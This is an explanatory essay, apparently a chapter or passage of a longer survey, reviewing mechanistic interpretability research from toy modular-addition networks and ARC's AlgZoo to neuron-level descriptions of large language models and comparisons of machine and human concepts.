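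In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, largely the same team (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more abstract account that covers all these networks. In this account, the neurons for each frequency narrow the answer to a group of candidates that are close together on that frequency's circle, and the network picks the candidate that the groups have in common. This resembles identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

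The original accounts described the inputs and outputs of the network's middle layer, but their only evidence for what the layer did came from running it on every pair of numbers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that in Pizza networks this layer approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles give the wave that the network needs. The same explanation worked for another 150 networks, and it let the researchers put a limit on the layer's error without trying every pair.

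In all these accounts, the networks turn numbers into angles and combine a few frequencies, and that description is enough for many purposes. But even with full access to a tiny network and a complete understanding of its task, researchers needed years to work out the middle step, and they still haven't agreed on one description of it.

### From networks to programs

People did most of this work by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate it with MIPS, which turns a trained network into a Python program. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time. After each item, the network updates its hidden state, a set of numbers that contains all it keeps from the items it has read.

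MIPS looks for the smallest recurrent network that can learn a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights, looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden state, and searches for short formulas that describe how they change. For a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits. In words, the program that MIPS wrote repeats two rules:

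```
digit = 1 if an odd number of (carry, a, b) are 1, otherwise 0
next carry = 1 if at least two of (carry, a, b) are 1, otherwise 0
```

This is the carrying method taught in school, applied to binary numbers. The evidence for a carry is much stronger here than for Llama 3.1 8B, because the carry is one of only two bits in this network's hidden state. The researchers also used verification software to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers.

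Another example shows why the simplification step matters. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without this step produced a program with lines such as

```
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
```

and starting values such as 198 and 483. The program gives the right answers, but a reader would struggle to say what it does. When MIPS first changed the coordinates of the hidden state, the resulting program simply stored the last five numbers and added them.

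MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when asked to write programs from examples, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo missed. The researchers had discarded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on almost half of a favourable sample. For example, it could not extract a program for finding the largest number so far or the most common number. The networks for finding the most common number stored continuous quantities, while MIPS looks for whole numbers. People could already program solutions to all the tasks, so the result is weak evidence about tasks for which nobody has written a program.

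### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using proofs to measure how well people understand a network. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. Someone who does understand the network should be able to prove a similar result with much less calculation.

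These networks use attention to give larger numbers more weight, then copy the numbers in proportion to their weights. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the list 20, 23, 21, 22, the number 23 gets about 71% of the total weight, so the network outputs it. A proof that uses this fact can cover many lists at once.

| What the proof uses | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
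|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside of the network | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also the way attention grows with the size of a number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker, because a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything it leaves out. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger when the simplified account matched the network more closely. A short proof with a strong guarantee is therefore good evidence that the simplified account is faithful to the network.

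The method has trouble with small errors that follow no pattern. In practice such errors mostly don't build up, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they do unless it shows why they can't. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified four of the matrices in a network with only one layer, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why errors don't build up. They also concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

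### AlgZoo

ARC doubts that proofs can work for large networks and asks for estimates instead. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (the numbers set by training), as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The largest one ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but failed to understand it.

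ARC's test is whether someone can produce a good mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of a network's performance deduced from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, a guess of 10% accuracy is a mechanistic estimate, but a very crude one. A good estimate should be at least as accurate, on average, as random sampling with the same amount of computation. This is a high standard, since running the network on 10,000 random lists is enough to measure an accuracy of 95% to within about 0.2 percentage points. For full understanding, ARC also requires a low total in surprise accounting.

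The family of networks that ARC has studied most has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks of a very simple kind:

new state = max(0, A × old state + B × next number)

scores = C × final state

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC hand-wrote a network that always finds it, using two neurons and ten weights, all 1 or −1. After the network processes both numbers, one neuron holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, and the other holds the amount by which it falls short, so at least one is always zero. For the list 3, 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0, so the network identifies the first number as the smaller.

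The trained ten-parameter network is similar but makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly and checked each region. In two of them, a pair of coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. A few calculations then give the error rate, whereas estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of lists. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the approach soon becomes impractical.

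The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between regions to reduce the amount of checking, and produced an estimate about as efficient as sampling. ARC also wrote an improved version of the network by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. There are too many regions to check, so ARC looked for meaningful features. It found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons and follow approximately these rules:

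neuron 2 = max(0, old neuron 2 + old neuron 4)

neuron 4 = max(0, next number − old neuron 2 − old neuron 4)

If a list begins 1, 4, 2, they behave as follows:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far. Three more neurons build on these two. One compares the newest number with the largest so far, and the other two do the same but leave out one of the recent numbers. This helps find the second-largest number, which is the largest one left after removing the maximum.

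ARC extended this idea to write a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. However, the handmade network has 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to them. So the handmade network shows that ARC understands one way to do the task, but not that it understands how the trained network does it. Most of the trained network's remaining 11 neurons have dense connections, and the errors in ARC's approximations grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC could understand the part that interacts weakly with everything else, much as one would expect from Simon's argument, but got stuck on the rest.

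One commenter on ARC's post has since described four neurons in terms of the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. This description explained 99.2% of the variation in the neurons' activations, though only about 95% for some subsets. The commenter had not fully worked out how the weights produce this behaviour or how the network keeps track of positions.

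Martin Keane found that the network gets every list right when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, so its mistakes come from interference by the other numbers. Removing almost any neuron badly hurt its accuracy. The network also seemed to encode the answer in two ways, depending on which of the two largest numbers came first. Asked whether this could become a mechanistic estimate, Keane worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once those are known, the rest of the calculation is ordinary linear algebra. This is progress, but Keane was unsure whether it met the challenge.

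In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still described networks of this size as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret". By contrast, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling on wide layered networks with random weights.

A reader who has followed the table above knows something true and useful about the 432-parameter network, even though this understanding fails ARC's test. But an explanation that covers only how the network succeeds leaves out the 4.7% of lists it gets wrong. An explanation might also pass the test without making the network legible to people, and ARC accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach.

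### Training networks to have fewer connections

Dense connections are hard to read, so researchers have tried training networks without them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could without hurting its performance on the task.

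In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the right quotation mark, single or double. The circuit that does this is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects that a quotation mark of either kind is present, and another distinguishes double from single. At the end of the text, attention copies the kind of the opening mark. The circuit can do the task without the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task if the circuit's connections are removed.

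Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested inside other lists, so that the model can close the right number of brackets. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list should dilute the average and make the model underestimate the depth, and they constructed inputs that caused this error. Their explanation is more convincing because it predicted a new mistake and didn't only fit the model's correct answers.

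The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. But sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, although Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their results show that training can produce much more readable networks, but it requires far too much computation to be practical for the most capable models.

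### The same picture from different networks

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that produce the same output in different ways. Each network draws a picture by taking a point's coordinates and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked from random variations. One of these pictures is a skull. The researchers trained another network to draw the same skull in the usual way, by gradually adjusting its weights.

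The two skulls look almost identical, but the networks differ inside. Every neuron has an activation at every point in the image, so the researchers could draw each neuron's activations as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures show orderly parts of the design, such as its left-right symmetry. Changing a single weight can open and close the mouth while leaving the rest of the skull intact. In the trained network, the pictures are jumbled, and changing a weight tends to distort several features at once.

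Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because ideas that should be separate affect each other. The researchers suggest that large models may have the same problem, which could make them worse at generalising and learning new things.

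The experiment covers only a few pictures. The trained network learned from just one picture, so nothing in its training showed that a mouth can open. The bred skull descended from many earlier pictures, and selection among them may have favored parts that could change separately. Large models learn from far more varied data, so they may not resemble the network trained on the skull. A network can also look jumbled because researchers are viewing it in the wrong coordinates, as happened with modular multiplication.

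Still, the comparison shows that people can't tell from a model's output whether its internals are readable. It also complicates Flint's contrast between search and design, because a search by random variation and selection produced the tidier network. The people choosing the pictures probably helped make that network tidier, even though they never saw the networks' weights.

### From small networks to large ones

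Success with a small network may not carry over to a large one. In all the arithmetic experiments, researchers knew exactly what the right answer was, so they knew what to look for and could measure how much they had explained. But nobody has a formula for a good reply to a request for legal advice. The researchers also chose tasks with short solutions, while a language model has to store many facts that don't follow from any rule. And if small unexplained errors can ruin a guarantee for a network with one layer, they are likely to cause more trouble in a network with a hundred layers.

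Failure to understand small networks may not carry over to large ones either. Keane found that a network with 16 neurons has to use almost all of them for almost every list. A large network has more room to keep its features separate, and the results for sparse models suggest that extra size can help. Researchers can also choose which parts of a large network to study, and they may only need to understand one dangerous behaviour.

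ARC argues that understanding its small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks. This argument is convincing if the goal is to explain everything a model does, but less so if the goal is to learn whether the model uses a particular piece of information, which may be possible without explaining the rest of the model.

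## Observations of large trained networks

To study a large network, researchers usually choose a type of component, such as the neuron, and ask how many they can describe. In 2023, they could describe almost none of the neurons in language models. In 2026, a researcher at one company put the share at about 90%, which started a dispute about what such descriptions are worth.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

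Each layer of a transformer has an attention block and a block of neurons called an MLP. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running total passed from layer to layer. Polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, suggest that not every neuron matches one readable feature of the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that such a match would be very convenient.

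Networks also seemed to have too few neurons to give each concept its own. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that a network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could hold at most 1,000 concepts.

Superposition is a way round this limit. Suppose two neurons have to store three features, A, B and C. The network can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

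A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for A is then 1, and the readings for B and C are −0.5, which become zero. The network has stored three features in two neurons without error. If A and B occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and both readings drop to 0.5, but this adds little to the average error if the two rarely coincide.

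A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, and this works better with more neurons. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 neurons typically overlap by only about 3%, so the space can hold far more than 1,000 features that barely interfere with one another. But each neuron then takes part in many features, which makes it polysemantic.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses "superposition" only for networks that represent more features than their activations have dimensions. If two neurons store only two features, along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features. This is not superposition, because there are as many dimensions as features, and a change of coordinates separates the features perfectly.

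Researchers who believed in superposition tried to undo it with learned dictionaries. The most common kind, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The d's are learned directions, usually many more than there are neurons, and each f gives the strength of one direction. Training pushes most of the f's to zero, and researchers hope that the few that stay nonzero for any piece of text will each mean one thing.

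Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a sum of dictionary entries never quite equals the real activations, and that nobody can interpret the difference. One concept may also split across several entries. The usual scores often fail to distinguish a dictionary for a trained network from one for a network with random weights.

Arora and colleagues also found that earlier comparisons with dictionary features had put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons measured the output of the MLP, where the contributions of many neurons have already been mixed together. The new test used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the verb has to agree with "secretaries". The researchers kept a chosen set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and set all the others to their average values. About 200 neurons, out of some 459,000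 at each position in the text, almost fully preserved the model's preference for the right verb, and dictionary features did no better. Circuits made of MLP outputs were about 100 times larger.

### The claim that networks are already clean

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) went much further. Its author, Nick Cammarata, helped discover the cat-and-car neuron and popularise superposition, and now argues that both were misread. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, so he and his colleagues have a commercial interest in the answer. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

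Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image network that Olah and colleagues studied. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with architectural changes that engineers had later introduced to help deep layers learn. He kept its size and training images the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible.

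The number of neurons did not change, so a shortage of neurons can't have made the old network hard to read. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of network. The last layer of an image classifier feeds straight into labels that people chose, so its neurons are unusually likely to match human categories. The neurons of older networks may also really be harder to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, explanations of single neurons were less complete and less interpretable than explanations of principal components, the combinations of neurons that vary most.

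A further experiment more directly tests superposition, the idea that networks combine unrelated features in the same neuron when they run short of space. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay on a Chinese technology site, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Under superposition, each of the ten neurons should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, each covered a broader category, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Although it comes from only one layer of one network, this result is evidence against superposition.

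雷峰网 reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, because a fox's pointed face and a jet of flame also activate it, while round objects such as balls and wheels suppress it.

### Poles and recursive generalisation

For language models, Cammarata counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The neurons in InceptionV1 replace negative totals with zero, but those in many current language models work differently:

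activation = SiLU(gate) × up

Here "gate" and "up" are two weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. If the gate is 3, an up of 2 gives an activation of 5.7 and an up of −2 gives −5.7. If the gate is −3, the activation stays within 0.3 of zero for either value of up. So the gate mostly controls whether the neuron acts, while the sign of up controls the direction in which it pushes the rest of the network, and the two directions can serve different purposes.

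Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns against taking the numbers too literally, because they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before people ignore it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which someone could fairly count as one job or three.

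Most of the neurons that still look polysemantic show what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new responses from its existing ones. In his example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron seems to respond to two unrelated things, but its history connects them, which wouldn't be the case if the responses had been packed together arbitrarily.

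However, people can invent a path between almost any two things. 雷峰网 illustrates the idea with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers, spreads to yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields, and finally responds to broccoli. If someone thinks of an explanation like this after seeing the finished neuron, it is merely plausible. Cammarata's observations of neurons during training are better evidence, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order. Another useful check would be to give the same judges invented neurons that combine responses at random. If the judges found a story for most of those too, the 90% would mean little.

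The tools and standards clearly matter. In one 2023 study that Cammarata cites, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In another, which he started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Models have changed since then, but those changes are unlikely to explain the whole jump from 1.7% to 90%.

### Testing the descriptions

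Goodfire followed the essay with measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In such a model, each layer's neurons form many groups, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word).

They began by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero at every step. The model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. So the model's predictions at any step depend mostly on a small share of the neurons. But average loss can change little even when a lot is left out. Bushnaq complained in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a dictionary might capture only half or even a tenth of a model's features while the loss changed by a small fraction of a unit.

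For example, suppose a model's average loss is 3 bits per token, and losing a rare skill cuts the probability it assigns to the right token from 1/2 to 1/64 on one token in a thousand. That adds 5 bits to the loss on those tokens but only 0.005 bits to the average. The model could lose 17 such skills before its average loss rose by 2.9%, and one of them could be the skill a safety researcher was looking for.

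Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but random text is an easy comparison. One neuron responds to Colorado, and few random passages relate to the state, so a simple search for its name and its cities would probably score well too. Testing on passages about Utah would be a much better check of whether the description correctly states what the neuron does and doesn't respond to.

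A harder test used the descriptions in place of the neurons. The researchers deleted a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that another model had guessed token by token from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that any replacement could be expected to repair. If a deletion did 100 units of damage and 80 were repairable, the description would recover about 58. A vague description would fail this test, because the guesses must roughly match when and how strongly the neuron activates. But the test replaces only one neuron at a time, and small errors might build up if descriptions replaced thousands at once, much as they ruined the proofs of Gross and colleagues.

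The descriptions also let a model write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a sample of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions must therefore identify something that drives the neurons, though a neuron can have other triggers nobody has described.

Most neurons had a single function, or one whose effects far outweighed the others. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions work best for strong activations, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic. The neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare second function connected with tornadoes.

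All these results depend on the text that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want interpretability mainly for behaviour they did not expect, so tests should include unfamiliar material. It suggests gibberish, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and puzzles whose pattern the model can only learn from the prompt. It also sensibly proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, tell people more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

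### The critics and some outside support

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that several prominent researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who had called interpretability's technical progress incredible in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts 2025), said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Goodfire's measurements, published after he made these criticisms, answer the first but not the second.

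Hilton, of ARC, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure is no more exact than Cammarata's 90%, and both could be right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the parts whose function someone can state. Hilton's standard at ARC is much closer to a full account of how the weights produce the behaviour, and researchers do not yet understand even the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo by that standard.

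Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. His team had already given up on the most ambitious version of the project, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems whose solution would directly help make AI safe.

Researchers outside Goodfire have also found some support for using neurons to interpret networks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model has inputs that look unrelated, but it helps produce the same word, "John", for both the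 password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer. An automated description of what activates this neuron did not mention John.

The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models. These uses need only a few well-understood neurons, so they don't depend on whether the share of such neurons is 50% or 90%.

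### Where superposition may still occur

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile clean neurons with superposition. She expects networks near full capacity to use superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLPs. The residual stream needs more compression because it has to carry the results of every layer at once. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She adds that a method for splitting an MLP into its working parts found fewer parts than neurons, whereas superposition should produce more. Most of this is an argument about what would be efficient, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement.

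Networks store more facts than they have neurons, but this doesn't require neurons with arbitrary meanings. Each fact could use a different combination of neurons, and 1,000 neurons allow more than eight trillion combinations of five. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

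*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that sets the weights of an MLP, without training, so that it stores a chosen list of facts as tightly as information theory allows. People understand this memory completely because they designed it. Trained models store facts about as densely, which makes it plausible that they use a similar method, but two memories of equal capacity can work in different ways.

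### Naming the parts and explaining the whole

Even if every neuron had a clear name, a reader would still have to keep track of a very large number of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

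| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

At one second per name, a person would need 79 hours to read the names of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token. By this measure, larger models are less legible, even though each neuron matters more selectively. A particular question may involve far fewer neurons, such as the 200 for verb agreement.

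The study also found that Goodfire's figure depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it runs on every token. If that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. If that expert's neurons are selected on the same basis as all the others, the model needs about 12%.

The relations between neurons are harder still to understand. There are about 40 billion pairs among 286,000 neurons, and a reader can't tell from the names of two neurons how one affects the other. The direct effect of one neuron on a later one depends on how much the direction it writes to the residual stream overlaps with the direction the later one reads. But if the residual stream is crowded, unrelated directions also overlap slightly. A neuron for ships may have a sizeable connection to a neuron for recipes because there was no room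 to keep their directions separate.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied such connections in a one-layer transformer. They call a connection an interference weight if it joins two interpretable parts but is useless or harmful to the model. Some of these weights are large even though the parts they join are never active together on real text, so their size suggests a function that doesn't exist. Many connections between dictionary features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, likewise went unused over millions of tokens. A reader therefore has to know when a connection operates as well as how strong it is.

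Some structure exists only across groups of neurons. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a loop and the years of history along a smooth curve. Someone could find a feature for each day, name all seven correctly, and still miss the loop, just as someone who listed the neurons in a modular addition network would miss the angles.

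Directions may not have fixed meanings either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of directions that each worked for their own task but produced an unrelated third behaviour when added together. He trained these directions to behave this way, so they may be unlike any that a model uses by itself. Still, they show that a label such as "the direction for politeness" may be accurate only at the strengths someone has tested.

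### Do machines sort the world as people do?

People may be unable to name a part because they lack the concept for it, as with the hash table, so it helps to know how closely machine concepts match human ones.

Psychologists measure similarity with an odd-one-out task. A person sees three objects, such as a fire engine, a robin and a crow, and picks the one that fits least. From many such choices, researchers can infer a small set of dimensions on which people seem to compare objects. Each object gets a score on each dimension, and the similarity of two objects, s, is the sum of the products of their scores. The probability that someone pairs objects i and j, leaving out k, is then

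P(k is the odd one out) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ))

Suppose there are two dimensions, "animal" and "red", and the scores are (0, 2) for the fire engine, (2, 1) for the robin and (2, 0) for the crow. The similarity is 4 for the robin and the crow, 2 for the fire engine and the robin, and 0 for the fire engine and the crow. The formula gives the fire engine an 87% chance of being the odd one out. If we double every score for redness, the similarity of the fire engine and the robin rises to 8, and the crow becomes the most likely odd one out. Two minds can therefore have the same dimensions but disagree about which things are similar because they weight the dimensions differently.

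Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave this task to language models, including some that accept images, and collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 everyday objects. They fitted 66 dimensions to these choices. People could easily name most of the dimensions, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgements. The dimensions also matched patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places.

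This is good evidence that the models can reproduce human similarity judgements, but weaker evidence about how they work internally. A language model was trained on much human writing about animals and vehicles, and could answer as a person would without using the same categories for other tasks. The dimensions summarise the model's answers, so they do not show that its neurons are organised in the same way.

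Mahner and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* by computing the odd one out directly from an image classifier's internal activations. The network's dimensions looked interpretable at first and included both visual properties and meanings. But visual properties such as texture and shape dominated, while people relied mainly on what the objects were. Direct comparison also revealed differences between network and human dimensions that seemed to deserve the same label. Someone who named a dimension after its highest-scoring objects could therefore wrongly conclude that the network shared a human concept, when it had only a rough substitute.

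The mismatch also depends on how general the categories are. People know that a robin is more like a crow than a fire engine, and that both birds are more like a lizard than a chair. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found that image models often fail to capture this hierarchy, particularly its broad distinctions. The researchers trained one model to imitate human odd-one-out choices, used it to label many more images, and adjusted other models to match those labels. The adjusted models agreed better with people and generalised better to unfamiliar images.

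Learning from pictures does not automatically produce human-like categories, but training can add them with no apparent loss of ability. This is encouraging for anyone who wants models whose parts people can name. However, similarity judgements only show which objects a model groups together, and a model could group them exactly as people do while computing its answer in a way nobody can follow.

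### Do models converge on the same concepts?

Some researchers expect the match to improve as models get better. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different designs and training data converge on a shared representation of reality. Their best-known evidence compares models that take only pictures as input with models that take only text. For each of about 1,000 captioned pictures, they listed the ten most similar pictures according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted the items that appeared in both lists. Better language models had more overlap with image models.

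The highest score was about 0.16, which means the lists shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement with a lot of noise or poor agreement.

Two tests from 2026 weaken the case. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to millions of items instead of about a thousand, and agreement between models fell substantially. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a dog picture may be the few other dogs, so two models can agree just by recognising dogs. With a million pictures, they must also match on which dogs are most alike, and they mostly do not. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer, stronger language models no longer moved closer to image models.

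Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common measures of similarity tend to rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the items and measuring the similarity that remained by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement between models on which items were close neighbours remained significant.

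The evidence suggests that different models tend to agree on broad categories, which are also the ones people most often have words for. Agreement on finer distinctions would matter more to someone trying to read an unfamiliar model, but the comparisons between models and the theorem about natural latents, which requires identical predictions, give the least assurance of it. tsogt's *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* goes well beyond this evidence when it asserts that the hypothesis is right and that weaker models can therefore interpret stronger ones.

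## Experiments on what people can follow

Someone using an account of a computation has to keep its parts in mind. How many parts she can manage depends on her memory, her training and how the account presents them. Psychologists studied these limits with puzzles long before anyone tried to interpret a large neural network.

### One puzzle, three sets of rules

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and, in its smallest version, three disks of different sizes. A player moves one disk at a time from peg to peg, takes only the top disk from a pile, and never puts a disk on a smaller one. Psychologists have disguised the puzzle as stories about monsters holding globes. The stories are isomorphs of the original, which means every position and legal move in one version corresponds to a position and legal move in the others, as with number scrabble and noughts and crosses.

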